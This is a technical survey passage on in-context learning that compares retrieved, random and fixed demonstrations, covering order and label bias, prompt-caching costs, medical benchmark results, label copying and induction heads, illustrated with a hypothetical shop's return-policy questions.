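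### Order and label balance

In early work, the order of demonstrations could determine whether a prompt worked. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, gave a 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 model four labelled film reviews and asked it to classify a fifth. Reordering the four could move accuracy from 54.3%, close to guessing, to 93.4%.

They traced much of this to two biases. Recency bias is a tendency to repeat answers from near the end of the prompt, and majority-label bias is a tendency to give the answer that appears most often in the prompt. When three positive reviews were followed by one negative, the model labelled nearly 90% of new reviews negative, so recency bias outweighed majority-label bias in this case.

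Both biases also appeared when the model had to recall facts. With four demonstrations, 50.2% of its answers repeated one of the four demonstrated answers, although a demonstrated answer was correct for only 24.7% of the questions. It repeated the last demonstration's answer 16.1 percentage points too often and the first one's 8.5 points too often.

Zhao and colleagues proposed a correction called contextual calibration. They replaced the new review with "N/A", which has no sentiment, and with one prompt the model still gave "positive" a probability of 61.8%. They then divided each label's probability for a real review by its probability for "N/A" and chose the label with the highest result. A fixed prompt needs only one measurement of this bias, but a retrieved prompt is different for every question, so the system would have to measure the bias each time.

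Order still matters in newer models, though usually less. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, tested 15 models, most of them small, with ten sets of demonstrations in ten orders each. The standard deviation in accuracy averaged 2.0 points when a set was reordered and 2.3 points when a different set was used. These figures can't be compared directly with Zhao and colleagues' gap between the best and worst order. For GPT-5 nano, order mattered slightly more than the choice of demonstrations. *OptiSeq* (2025) reports larger swings, about 17 points for text classification from reordering three demonstrations, and the best order differed between questions and between models.

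A common choice is to put the most similar retrieved pair last, next to the question. *D.Va* (2025), a paper on selecting demonstrations, supports a similar order, since its method did best with the less informative demonstrations first. However, because of recency bias, a near-miss could also be most harmful in the last position. Liu and colleagues found only small differences when they reordered KATE's demonstrations.

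Later work on majority-label bias is more reassuring. In *Beyond Performance*, Reif and Schwartz (2024) gave Llama-2 and Mistral models eight demonstrations on 197 two-label tasks, varying the mix from four of each label to eight of one. The mix made little difference until one label had only one demonstration or none, an exception that matters for retrieval. *BiasICL* (2025), which tests vision-language models, also cites work suggesting that newer models resist this bias better.

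Random selection rarely produces such a lopsided prompt. If two labels are equally common, eight random demonstrations will include seven or eight with the same label about 7% of the time. Retrieval can make these harmful prompts the usual case, because neighbours tend to share a label. If each of eight neighbours independently has a 90% chance of having a particular label, seven or eight of them will have it about 81% of the time.

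Retrieved pairs that all answer "yes" often do no harm, because the correct answer to the new question is usually "yes" too. The errors occur when it is "no". If a Larkfield customer asks about returning an opened water filter, for example, the prompt might contain eight pairs about kettles and toasters, all beginning with "Yes", and nothing to show that the shop ever refuses a return.

A prompt with a single demonstration shows only one answer, which is probably why most selection methods in *Delta-KNN* did much worse with one demonstration than with none. Zhao and colleagues saw GPT-3's accuracy on a 14-way topic task fall from 36.0% with no demonstrations to 25.9% with one, because the model kept repeating that demonstration's label.

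Tang and colleagues' remedy is to go through the possible labels in turn, taking one pair for each until the prompt is full. This is easy with two labels, but one of their datasets has 12, so a prompt needs at least 12 pairs to show every label, and some will be poor matches. Balancing can also bring in a near-miss. For the kettle question, the closest pair with the answer "no" is the filter pair, so a balanced prompt would always include it.

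### What the answer field holds

The stored answer to the question about the unboxed kettle could be just "Yes". It could also give a short reason, that Larkfield accepts opened appliances for 30 days after delivery. Or it could be a worked solution that identifies the product type, finds the rule, and compares the delivery date with the deadline.

Chandra and colleagues tested the most basic version of this choice, which is whether to include the answer at all. They gave Phi-2 the nearest neighbours either with their labels or with the labels removed, and report these F1 scores:

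| Task | No demonstrations | Neighbours without labels | Neighbours with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (SST2) | 89.1 | 73.4 | 92.5 |
| Type of question (TREC) | 35.3 | 42.9 | 61.9 |
| Grammatical or not (CoLA) | 25.6 | 24.7 | 64.3 |
| Does one text follow from another (RTE) | 67.4 | 61.4 | 72.4 |

Removing the labels lowered scores by 11 to 40 points, and on three of the four tasks, similar questions without answers gave worse results than no demonstrations. Chandra and colleagues describe the loss as not large, which is hard to reconcile with these columns. For this model, at least, most of the benefit of retrieved pairs came from their answers.

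A bare answer in a demonstration also shows the model what format to use, which matters when a program reads the output. Dwivedi and Soni asked for the category name only, but Llama 3.3 70B often wrote a sentence, and their first scoring program marked many of those answers wrong. Fixing the program raised the model's score by as much as 206%. The fixed program takes the first category name it finds, so it would probably read "a World Cup report, so Sports" as "World".

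A bare answer doesn't explain why it is right. If the filter pair's answer is only "No", nothing in the prompt connects the refusal with filters. The full answer mentions filters and hygiene, which makes clear that the rule doesn't apply to kettles. A short explanation therefore probably gives some protection against near-misses.

Full solutions make the prompt much longer. In *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators* (2026), a GSM8K question without demonstrations averaged 69 tokens (words or pieces of words). Eight pairs with worked solutions lengthened the prompt to 1,602 tokens, about 190 more per pair, mostly for the solution. Adding such pairs can lower accuracy for reasoning models, which write their own long solutions.

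### The cost of a prompt that changes

A model computes a set of intermediate numbers for each token in a prompt, and those numbers depend only on that token and the ones before it. If two prompts begin with the same text, a provider can therefore store the numbers from the first prompt and reuse them in the second, up to the first token that differs. This is called prompt caching.

A fixed prompt suits caching well, because only the new question at the end changes. In *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, eight worked solutions raised the compute for one question from 3,180 to 29,350 billion arithmetic operations on Llama-3.1-8B. Caching the demonstrations reduced it to 3,340 billion.

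A prompt with retrieved demonstrations loses nearly all of the saving from caching, because the demonstrations change with every question and only the text before them can stay in the cache. *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt* (2025) distinguishes four places for demonstrations, from the start of the system prompt, which holds the general instructions, to the end of the user's message. If a system puts retrieved pairs at the start of the system prompt, it can't even reuse the instructions.

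A mixed prompt begins with a large fixed block of demonstrations, followed by a few retrieved ones and then the question. Suppose each pair takes 190 tokens, the question takes 70, and a reused token costs a tenth as much as a new one. Leaving out the instructions, the first filling of the cache and the model's reply, the prompts compare as follows:

| Prompt | Reused tokens | New tokens | Cost, in new tokens |
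|---|---|---|---|
| 100 fixed pairs | 19,000 | 70 | 1,970 |
| 100 retrieved pairs | 0 | 19,070 | 19,070 |
| 80 fixed and 20 retrieved | 15,200 | 3,870 | 5,390 |
| 5 retrieved pairs | 0 | 1,020 | 1,020 |

The large retrieved prompt costs almost ten times as much as the fixed one, and the mixed prompt costs less than three times as much. The small retrieved prompt is the cheapest, even though it doesn't use the cache. Losing the cache therefore raises costs substantially only for systems that show dozens or hundreds of pairs.

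Golchin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, tested prompts of 50 to 200 demonstrations on Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each prompt combined the 20 pairs most similar to the question with a fixed, cached set. The researchers chose the fixed set either at random or by clustering the test questions and taking pool examples close to each cluster's centre. The four datasets covered inference between sentences, classifying questions into 50 types, mathematics and choosing software tools.

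The mixed prompts matched full retrieval on the datasets where full retrieval was the best standard method, and beat it on the inference and tool datasets. On the tool dataset, similar pairs alone barely improved on a zero-shot prompt, random pairs helped, and mixing the two worked better than random pairs alone. On the question-type dataset with 50 demonstrations, adding similar pairs to a clustered block raised accuracy by more than 11% on Flash and more than 6% on Pro.

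They report that the mixed prompt cost nearly two times less than full retrieval at 50 demonstrations and ten times less at 200. These figures come from a formula, since they had no access to Google's actual compute use. If $c$ is the number of cached tokens, $s$ the number in the similar pairs and $t$ the number in the question, the work grows with

$$c(s+t) + (s+t)^2 = (s+t)(c+s+t)$$

Full retrieval recomputes every token, and its work grows with $(c+s+t)^2$. The reduction factor is therefore the total number of tokens divided by the number of new tokens, which is about ten for any model when 20 of 200 pairs are new.

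A large fixed block reduces accuracy so little because similarity matters most for the first few pairs. On the question-type dataset, full retrieval hardly improved after 50 demonstrations, while random selection was still catching up at 200. With a pool of only 100 examples, Golchin and colleagues found that a mixed prompt beat one containing the whole pool by about 3% to 6%. For the clustered version, they used the test questions to choose the fixed block. A working system doesn't have its future questions, but it could cluster past ones.

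Retrieved pairs can also be cached. *Efficient Many-Shot In-Context Learning with Dynamic Block-Sparse Attention* (2025) describes a system that processes the pool in blocks in advance, retrieves blocks with BM25, joins their stored results and corrects them for their new positions. Ou and colleagues do the same with single pairs, and their method was 4.6 times faster on average than the block version.

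Going by the memory figures for Llama-3.1-8B, this method would need nearly 100 gigabytes of storage for Larkfield's 4,000 pairs at 190 tokens each. The shop would also have to run the model itself, because hosted models generally let customers reuse only the unchanged beginning of a prompt.

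## How much retrieved pairs improve answers over random and fixed ones

Retrieval requires an encoder and a search, and it loses most of the savings from prompt caching, so it is only worth using if it produces better answers than a simpler prompt. The size of the improvement depends heavily on which simpler prompt is the baseline. Random pairs already show the model the task and the expected form of an answer, so the gap between random and retrieved pairs measures what similarity adds. A zero-shot prompt is usually easier to beat than random pairs, and a fixed prompt carefully written by an expert is probably harder. Few researchers have used such an expert prompt as their baseline.

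### GPT-3 with its nearest neighbours

Liu and colleagues published the founding result, on KATE, in 2021. They first tested GPT-3 on 100 questions from Natural Questions, a dataset of factual questions that people typed into Google. For each question, they gave the model either the 10 closest pairs in the pool or the 10 farthest. GPT-3 answered 46% correctly with the closest pairs and 31% with the farthest. Answers had to match a reference answer exactly, apart from articles and punctuation.

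The main test used three sets of factual questions. Each prompt contained 64 pairs, except on TriviaQA, where prompts contained 10 because 64 would not fit within GPT-3's limit of 2,048 tokens. The researchers compared random pairs with nearest neighbours found by three versions of the RoBERTa encoder. They also tested returning the stored answer to the nearest question without using GPT-3. The table gives the percentage of exact matches.

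| Method | Natural Questions | Web Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, random pairs | 28.6 | 41.0 | 59.2 |
| Nearest stored answer, no GPT-3 | 24.0 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| GPT-3, neighbours from the plain encoder | 40.0 | 47.7 | 57.5 |
| GPT-3, neighbours from an encoder trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another | 40.8 | 50.6 | 60.9 |
| GPT-3, neighbours from the same encoder after further training to rate sentence similarity | 41.6 | 50.2 | 62.4 |

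On Natural Questions, GPT-3 scored 13 points higher with pairs from the best retriever than with random pairs. Copying the answer to the most similar stored question was right for 24.0% of questions, so GPT-3 must have done more than repeat the top match. But 24.0% is high for a method that does no reasoning, which suggests that many test questions had a close counterpart in the pool. Such overlap can inflate gains.

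On TriviaQA, the exception, neighbours from the plain encoder did worse than random pairs, and the two encoders with extra training beat random pairs by only 1.7 and 3.2 points. GPT-3 got almost 60% right with random pairs, so it probably knew many of these answers already, and a prompt with 10 pairs also has less chance of containing a useful one than a prompt with 64. A lack of relevant pairs doesn't explain the result, because the nearest stored answer was right about as often as on the other datasets.

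Three of the Natural Questions examples show different ways in which a neighbour can help:

- **The Mughal Gardens.** The question asks which garden the Mughal Gardens of Rashtrapati Bhavan, the Indian president's residence, are modelled on. One neighbour asks nearly the same thing and has the answer "The Persian style of architecture". GPT-3 answered "The Persian gardens", which is right. With random pairs it named the Shalimar gardens.
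- **Zeus.** The question asks which city Zeus was the patron god of, and the expected answer is Olympia. One neighbour asks where the statue of Zeus at Olympia stood. Here the useful word is in the neighbour's question, and its stored answer, "In the Temple of Zeus", would have been wrong. With random pairs GPT-3 answered "Athens".
- **The Dewey decimal system.** The question asks where the system came from. With random pairs, GPT-3 took this to be about a place and named the Library of Congress. The neighbours ask where the formula for the area of a circle came from (Archimedes) and where the Jack Russell got its name (Reverend John Russell). They contain nothing about libraries, but they make clear that "where" can call for a person, and GPT-3 answered "Melvil Dewey".

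The pairs worked purely as examples only in the Dewey case. In the other two cases, they supplied a fact, as a document would.

In a sentiment test, GPT-3 classified film reviews from one dataset (IMDB) using three labelled sentences from another (SST-2) as demonstrations. Accuracy was 88.0% with random pairs and 92.0% with neighbours from the plain encoder. A majority vote among those neighbours' labels, without GPT-3, was right for 50.2% of reviews, no better than chance, so GPT-3 can't have gained by repeating the labels. With an encoder trained on the sentiment labels, the vote alone reached 92.5%, and GPT-3 raised that only to 93.4%.

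Liu and colleagues describe a random baseline that drew new pairs for every review in this task, but each run probably reused one random set. Their five runs had a standard deviation of 2.7 points, whereas fresh draws for each of 25,000 reviews should have produced differences of only a few tenths of a point. If so, the retrieved pairs were compared with fixed random sets, and a lucky fixed set might well match them.

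They also asked GPT-3 to turn cells from Wikipedia tables into a sentence, giving it two demonstrations. The BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference text, rose from 28.4 with random pairs to 40.3 with neighbours. One table gave a basketball player's games, points, rebounds and assists. With random pairs, GPT-3 reported the points and then invented a senior year at the University of Texas. With neighbours, which described other players' points, rebounds and assists, it reported all three figures and invented nothing.

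On Natural Questions, KATE's retrieved pairs gave higher accuracy than random pairs at every prompt size from 5 to 64 pairs. Accuracy with retrieved pairs also rose as the pool grew from 1,000 to 70,000 pairs, while accuracy with random pairs barely changed. Accuracy varied only from 41.6% to 42.8% across different orders of the 64 retrieved pairs.

### A pool of 100 pairs

Most organisations don't have 70,000 solved questions. Su, Kasai and colleagues (2022), in *Selective Annotation Makes Language Models Better Few-Shot Learners*, asked what someone should do who has thousands of questions but can afford to write answers for only 100 of them. Their method, vote-k, picks the 100 as follows:

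1. It embeds all the questions and links each one to its 150 nearest neighbours.
2. It gives a candidate question one point for every unlabelled question that has it as a neighbour. That point shrinks tenfold for each neighbour of the unlabelled question that already has a label. The method picks the highest scorer, updates the scores and repeats until it has 10 questions.
3. Once people have labelled those 10, a language model uses them as demonstrations to answer all the remaining questions. The method sorts the questions into 100 groups by the model's confidence, drops the 10 most confident groups and takes the best-scoring question from each of the others.

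The resulting pool contains typical questions from many different regions of the data. Su and colleagues then tested each combination of two ways of choosing the pool and two ways of choosing the demonstrations. In HellaSwag, the model chooses the most plausible continuation of a text. In SST-5, it rates a film review's sentiment on a five-point scale, and in MWoZ, it records what a customer has requested so far in a conversation. The scores are percentages.

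| Pool of 100 | Demonstrations | HellaSwag | SST-5 | MWoZ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Random | 63.2 | 40.6 | 43.8 |
| Random | Similar | 65.2 | 44.2 | 47.2 |
| Vote-k | Random | 62.5 | 41.6 | 35.6 |
| Vote-k | Similar | 70.7 | 53.0 | 51.4 |

Choosing demonstrations by similarity added 2 to 4 points with a randomly chosen pool and 8 to 16 with the vote-k pool. A pool of 100 random pairs often contains nothing close to a new question, so the nearest neighbour may be little better than a random pair. When demonstrations were drawn at random, the vote-k pool was no better than the random one, and on MWoZ it was much worse, perhaps because it contains more pairs that are useful only for a particular kind of question.

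Su and colleagues also used vote-k to choose 18 pairs, few enough to show them all with every question. This fixed prompt beat retrieval from 100 randomly chosen pairs on 6 of 10 datasets. Retrieval from 100 vote-k pairs scored higher than the fixed prompt, with 53.0% against 47.6% on SST-5 and 51.4% against 42.8% on MWoZ, but it needed more than five times as many labels. Going by these results, a shop with no archive should first write a few answers to varied and typical questions, and leave retrieval until it has more.

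### Medical questions

Retrieval is often one part of a larger method, and the published gain then measures the effect of the whole method. *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (Nori, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known case, Medprompt, which was developed for GPT-4. GPT-4 first writes out its reasoning and an answer for every question in the pool, and the system discards pairs with wrong answers. For a new question, the system retrieves the five nearest pairs with their reasoning. GPT-4 then answers five times, with the multiple-choice options in a different order each time, and the system returns the most frequent answer.

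On MedQA, a set of 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, Medprompt scored 90.2%, while GPT-4 with a simple five-example prompt scored 81.4%. Nori and colleagues added the parts of Medprompt one at a time and attribute 3.4 points to the generated reasoning, 2.2 to having examples at all, and 2.2 to the vote. Of the total gain of about 9 points, that leaves roughly one point, or 13 questions, for the switch from random to similar examples. They warn that the parts interact, so each part's measured contribution depends on the order in which they add them.

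Nori and colleagues are also among the few to have tested a fixed prompt written by experts. GPT-4 scored 83.8% with five worked examples that clinicians had written for Med-PaLM 2, Google's medical model, and 86.9% with a fixed set of five examples whose reasoning GPT-4 had written. Neither figure includes voting. Adding 2.2 points for voting to the 86.9% gives about 89%, so by this rough estimate, too, retrieval adds only about a point. Nori and colleagues did not compare the clinicians' prompt directly with retrieved examples.

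Chai and Zomorrodi (2025), in *Prompt engineering does not universally improve Large Language Model performance*, applied Medprompt to 36 textbook cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. They tested ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B on several steps of a doctor's work, using either the three most similar cases or three random ones as examples.

Medprompt with retrieved cases raised ChatGPT-4o's score on choosing diagnostic tests from 30.8% to 50.7%, but lowered its score on listing possible diagnoses from 71.1% to 56.0%. The baseline was a prompt without examples, required reasoning or voting, so this comparison doesn't show that the retrieved cases caused the drop. The retrieved cases did not consistently beat random ones.

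Several features of this study make it weak evidence against retrieval:

- The pool contained about 30% of the cases for each task, so at most about 11. The three nearest of 11 cases may not be near at all.
- Cases that a model solved correctly with step-by-step reasoning went into the pool, and the ones it got wrong went into the test set. The test therefore favoured cases on which step-by-step reasoning had already failed, which probably made both versions of Medprompt look worse than they are.
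- The score is the share of correct options that the model selected. A model can raise it by selecting more options, right or wrong.

Few of the differences were statistically significant.

*Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the newest and most careful of these medical tests. It re-examines a method that puts the notes and outcomes of similar patients into the prompt before asking about a new one. The method's developers had reported a large gain over a zero-shot prompt for patients with brain tumours. Zhan and colleagues point out that this comparison changes the wording of the instruction, the presence of examples, and their similarity to the patient all at once. They used hospital records from patients with 11 kinds of cancer and asked Qwen3-8B whether each patient would die within 90 days of leaving hospital.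 The test set had 5,666 records and 912 deaths.

Their main measure was AUROC, the chance that the model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than random guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Accuracy here is the share of correct predictions when the model predicts death for any risk score of at least 0.5.

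| Prompt | AUROC | Accuracy (%) | Predicted to die (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples, original wording | 0.828 | 46.9 | 69 |
| No examples, wording matched to the prompts with examples | 0.858 | 75.1 | 36 |
| Five random patients | 0.809 | 82.7 | 18 |
| Five similar patients | 0.818 | 82.8 | 18 |

Using similar patients as examples raised accuracy far above that of the original zero-shot prompt, but random patients raised it just as much. Both kinds of example made the model's ranking of patients worse. Accuracy rose because the model had been predicting far too many deaths and the examples made it predict fewer. Only 16% of the patients died, so predicting survival for everyone would have scored 83.6%, higher than either prompt with examples. Keeping the zero-shot prompt and moving the cut-off for predicting death raised accuracy to 86.5%.

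Across the 11 cancers pooled, the estimated AUROC gap between using similar and random patients as examples was 0.006 (95% interval −0.006 to 0.018), within the 0.03 margin set before the test for treating them as equivalent. Examples chosen by a stronger encoder scored 0.021 above random ones, but the prompt without examples still scored 0.019 higher. With the larger Qwen3-32B, similar patients were again no better than random ones.

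These results probably don't carry over to factual questions. Even when two patients have very similar notes, one patient's death is only weak evidence that the other will die, while a stored answer about a kettle is enough to answer most later questions about that kettle. But the wording of the baseline prompt matters for factual questions too. Here, rewording the zero-shot prompt changed AUROC more than replacing random patients with similar ones did.

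### General benchmarks

Tang, Peng and Huang (2025), in *On Theoretical Interpretations of Concept-Based In-Context Learning*, report gains from similarity on general knowledge and science exams. They used six open models with 8 to 32 billion weights and five demonstrations per question. Averaged over the models, choosing similar demonstrations instead of random ones gave these accuracies:

| Benchmark | Random | Similar | Gain |
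|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (school and professional exams in 57 subjects) | 76.46 | 78.74 | 2.28 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version) | 52.43 | 55.18 | 2.75 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 51.19 | 55.47 | 4.28 |
| GPQA-Diamond (the hardest GPQA questions) | 56.12 | 61.04 | 4.92 |

Tang, Peng and Huang suggest that similar examples matter more when a question needs deeper reasoning. That is plausible, but they did not use ordinary prompting. Their method takes an embedding from the language model for each question together with each possible answer. From the demonstrations it estimates a set of weights, and it then picks the answer whose embedding scores highest under those weights. Their similarity score comes from a bound on the method's expected error:

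$$\text{error} \le \frac{K}{n}\,\lambda_1\!\left(F_*F_n^{-1}\right)\lambda_1(A)$$

$n$ is the number of demonstrations and $K$ is the length of the embeddings. $F_*$ is a matrix built from the new question's embeddings, $F_n$ is the average of the matrices built the same way from the demonstrations, and $\lambda_1$ is a matrix's largest eigenvalue, which measures how far the matrix can stretch a vector. The matrix $A$ depends on how uncertain the demonstrations' answers are. Only the middle term depends on how well the demonstrations match the question, and the score is the reciprocal of that term. Pairs that suit this small predictor may not be the ones that help a model when they are placed in its prompt.

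Another large test, *FEWMMBENCH* (Dogan, Kesen and colleagues, 2026), compared random and similar demonstrations in 26 open models that take both images and text. The models did nine kinds of task, such as counting objects and judging where they are, with zero, four or eight demonstrations. Accuracy was nearly identical with similar and random demonstrations for almost every model and task, and eight were not consistently better than four. The largest model had 9 billion weights, so the result may not hold for stronger ones.

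### Fixed prompts as the baseline

Liu and colleagues, Chai and Zomorrodi, Zhan and colleagues, Dogan and colleagues, and Tang, Peng and Huang all compared examples chosen by similarity with examples chosen at random. Researchers who use a fixed prompt often choose its examples at random too. *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* (2025), a study of errors in clinical notes, calls its baseline "static prompting", but its ten examples were sampled at random from the training set.

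Yagnik, Jhaveri and colleagues (2024), in *MedLM*, placed the same two random pairs before every medical question they put to GPT-3.5. The pairs came from MedQuAD, a set of 47,457 question-answer pairs from websites of the US National Institutes of Health. Retrieving the two nearest pairs instead improved the results only slightly. They then trained a classifier to sort questions into 16 types, such as symptoms or treatments, and searched only among pairs of the same type. This raised BLEU-1, a measure of word overlap with the reference answer, from 3.4 to 7.1. On ROUGE-1, the overlap measure they consider most important, the fixed prompt still scored slightly higher, at 0.232 against 0.222. Neither score measures whether the medical advice is correct.

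The clearest improvement over a fixed prompt comes from *Query Suggestion for Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Dynamic In-Context Learning* (Spaeh, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The paper studies assistants that answer questions about a company's invoices and orders by calling software tools. When an assistant can't answer a question, the paper's system suggests a similar one that it can answer. The test used about 2,000 to 2,800 real user questions per assistant.

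The system first replaces specific values with placeholders, so "invoices processed in September 2021" becomes "invoices processed in [timespan]". It then retrieves up to five past questions the assistant could answer and five it couldn't, each with a short explanation. Because an assistant sometimes fails on a question it can normally answer, the system groups near-identical questions and uses roughly the majority result.

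The retrieved prompt produced more answerable suggestions than the fixed prompt for all three assistants. It also beat a version that returned the nearest answerable stored question with new values filled in. Its advantage appeared after about 500 past questions.

The retrieved examples probably did better because they contained information that the fixed prompt lacked. One explanation records that the assistant had returned Python code instead of an answer, from which the model can infer that this assistant doesn't run code. Someone who knew the tools well could have written some of that information into a fixed prompt for all questions. Spaeh and colleagues did not test such a prompt, so part of their gain may not depend on retrieval.

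### Where the gains are largest

**Specialised output formats.** Retrieval helped most on Rubin and colleagues' formal-notation tasks, where GPT-Neo almost always failed with random pairs and did far better with retrieved ones. A few random pairs can show what the notation looks like, but they seldom contain the construction that the new sentence needs. Retrieval also helped on Liu and colleagues' table descriptions, but less.

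Retrieved pairs tend to help more when the label set is large or unusual. A random prompt with eight pairs can show at most eight labels. If there are 50, as in the question-type dataset that Golchin and colleagues used, the right one is usually missing, and the model may not have learned how the dataset divides its categories. Retrieval tends to include the right label and those most easily confused with it, which is probably why random selection needed so many more demonstrations than retrieval in their test. With two familiar labels, such as positive and negative, the gain is usually a few points at most.

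**Pools that cover the questions.** In Liu and colleagues' table task, some test tables share column names with the training set and others don't. Retrieved pairs added 16.6 BLEU points on the first group and 7.3 on the second. At Larkfield, the gain would be large for kettles and toasters and much smaller for a product that went on sale yesterday.

The evidence that retrieved pairs help weaker models more is less consistent. Tang, Peng and Huang found that similar examples added 3.1 points on MMLU for the 8-billion-weight version of Qwen3, 1.3 for the 14-billion version and 0.8 for the 32-billion one. Wang and colleagues' trained retriever also lost most of its advantage over BM25 with the strongest model they tried. But in Ji and colleagues' test, nearest neighbours beat random pairs with the strong DeepSeek-V4-Pro and not with the much weaker Llama3-8B.

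Some of the gains from demonstrations that people attribute to a model being weak may instead reflect a lack of instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests. In a test by Dogan and colleagues, some models without this training gained more than ten points from demonstrations, while models with it gained little or lost accuracy. Random demonstrations helped about as much as similar ones, so the models seem to have needed examples of the task more than examples close to the particular question. A small model may therefore need demonstrations but not retrieval.

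## How models copy the answer of a similar question

Accuracy alone can't show whether a model copied a stored answer, so researchers have changed the labels in the demonstrations and checked whether the model's output changed to match. Two papers from 2022 report results that seem to conflict.

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, gave six language models prompts with 16 randomly chosen demonstrations, then replaced each label with one drawn at random. On up to 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, scores fell by only 0 to 5 points. Other changes did more damage. Random English words in place of the real labels cost 5 to 16 points with ordinary scoring, and sentences from an unrelated source in place of the demonstrations' own text cost 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. The demonstrations seemed to help mainly by showing which answers were possible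 and what kind of text to expect. (GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, was an exception. It lost nearly 10 points on classification when every label was wrong.)

*Z-ICL* (Lyu et al., 2022) made a similar comparison with GPT-J on three sets of reviews. With random demonstrations, correct and random labels again gave about the same accuracy. With nearest neighbours as demonstrations, random labels gave much lower accuracy than correct ones. One test review called a media player cool but overpriced, and one of its three neighbours was "This player is not worth any price." When that neighbour was labelled "great", GPT-J labelled the test review "great". Changing only that label to "terrible" changed GPT-J's answer to "terrible".

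A randomly chosen review is rarely similar enough to the new one for its label to matter. A nearest neighbour has almost the same text as the new review, and the model tends to reuse its label. Lyu and colleagues call this the copying effect. Their comparison is convincing because they used the same model and datasets and changed only how they chose the demonstrations.

Retrieved demonstrations also need the right labels on tasks with many possible answers. Milios, Reddy and Bahdanau (2023), in *In-Context Learning for Text Classification with Many Labels*, had models sort users' requests into as many as 150 types and comments into emotions. The models relied on each example having its correct label, to a degree that varied with the dataset. On a dataset with 64 types of request, accuracy also fell when the researchers replaced the retrieved examples with others that had the same labels,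 so the models were using the similarity of the examples as well as the list of likely labels.

### A demonstration identical to the question

To measure the effect directly, Lyu and colleagues put the test review itself into the prompt as a demonstration, with either the right or the wrong label, and counted how often the model gave that label. The table shows these percentages beside the percentage of reviews that each model got wrong with no demonstrations.

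| Model | Gave the attached label when it was right | Gave the attached label when it was wrong | Wrong with no demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 90.8 | 73.9 | 26.8 |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion weights) | 94.2 | 81.7 | 42.8 |

The 90.8% is weak evidence of copying, because GPT-J got 73.2% of these reviews right without help. The wrong-label column is a cleaner measure. There are only two labels, so a model that gives the attached label makes an error. GPT-J's error rate rose from about 27% without help to 74% with the wrong label in its prompt. This measure is less clean for GPT-NeoX, which would have been wrong 43% of the time without help.

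The two columns together give a rough copy rate. Suppose a model copies on a share $c$ of the reviews and otherwise answers as if the identical demonstration were not there, with accuracy $m$. It then gives the attached label with probability

$$c + (1-c)\,m \;\text{ when the label is right,} \qquad c + (1-c)(1-m) \;\text{ when it is wrong.}$$

The sum of the two is $1 + c$, so $c$ is 0.908 + 0.739 − 1, or about 0.65, for GPT-J and about 0.76 for GPT-NeoX. The same equations give GPT-J an $m$ of 0.74, very close to its accuracy with no demonstrations, which is some reason to trust the estimate. They give GPT-NeoX an $m$ of 0.76, far above its 57% accuracy with no demonstrations, perhaps because the other demonstrations in the prompt helped it.

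These rates may not apply to a system that writes out its answers. Lyu and colleagues used the channel method of scoring, which picks the label that makes the review's text most probable. If the prompt already shows the same text after "great", the text becomes much more probable after "great", so this method probably encourages copying. Both models are also old. In a real pool, the stored answer to an identical question will usually be right, so copying it is harmless. The danger comes from nearly identical questions, and this test did not measure how often models copy the answers to those.

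### Attention heads that repeat earlier text

Researchers have traced some of this behaviour to particular parts of the model. Language models of this kind contain hundreds or thousands of attention heads. At each token, a head gives weight to certain earlier tokens and brings information forward from them. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe a type that completes repeated sequences. If a token A came before a token B earlier in the text, and A appears again, an induction head makes B more likely as the next token. In the simplest version, two heads in different layers work together:

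1. The earlier head copies information about each token into the position after it, so that B's position now records that A came before it.
2. When A appears again, the later head searches for a position with that record, finds B, and raises the probability of B.

The rule works for any A and B, including random ones, so these heads can repeat a sequence that never occurred in training.

In the Larkfield prompt with retrieved pairs, the customer's question ends "Can I still return it? Answer:". The filter pair contains exactly these words, followed by "No". The kettle and toaster pairs also contain "Answer:", but with different words before it. A head that matches recent tokens would favour the filter pair and push the model toward "No". The word "kettle" came earlier in the question and would not affect the match.

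Exact repetition can't explain the media player example, because the two reviews use different words. Olsson and colleagues suggest that similar heads do "fuzzy" matching, in which A only has to resemble the earlier token, and that such heads might account for most in-context learning in large models. When they removed induction heads from small models, in-context learning dropped sharply. For large models, their evidence was mostly correlational.

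*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) casts doubt on the broader claim. It compares induction heads with function vector heads, which carry a compact description of the task, in 12 models with up to 7 billion weights on 19 tasks, using ten demonstrations per prompt. Some heads are of both types. When the researchers removed induction heads but kept the strongest function vector heads, models with more than a billion weights lost about as much accuracy as when they removed heads at random. Removing function vector heads reduced accuracy far more. Yin and Steinhardt attribute much of the disagreement to Olsson and colleagues' measure, which compares how well a model predicts the 500th and the 50th token of a text and is a poor predictor of accuracy on tasks with demonstrations.

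*Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) supports the older view for pattern-finding tasks. Neither side's result settles how much induction heads contribute to answer copying. Yin and Steinhardt measured how well models learn a task from demonstrations that were not chosen for similarity to the question. A head could contribute little to that ability and still bias the answer toward a near-miss.

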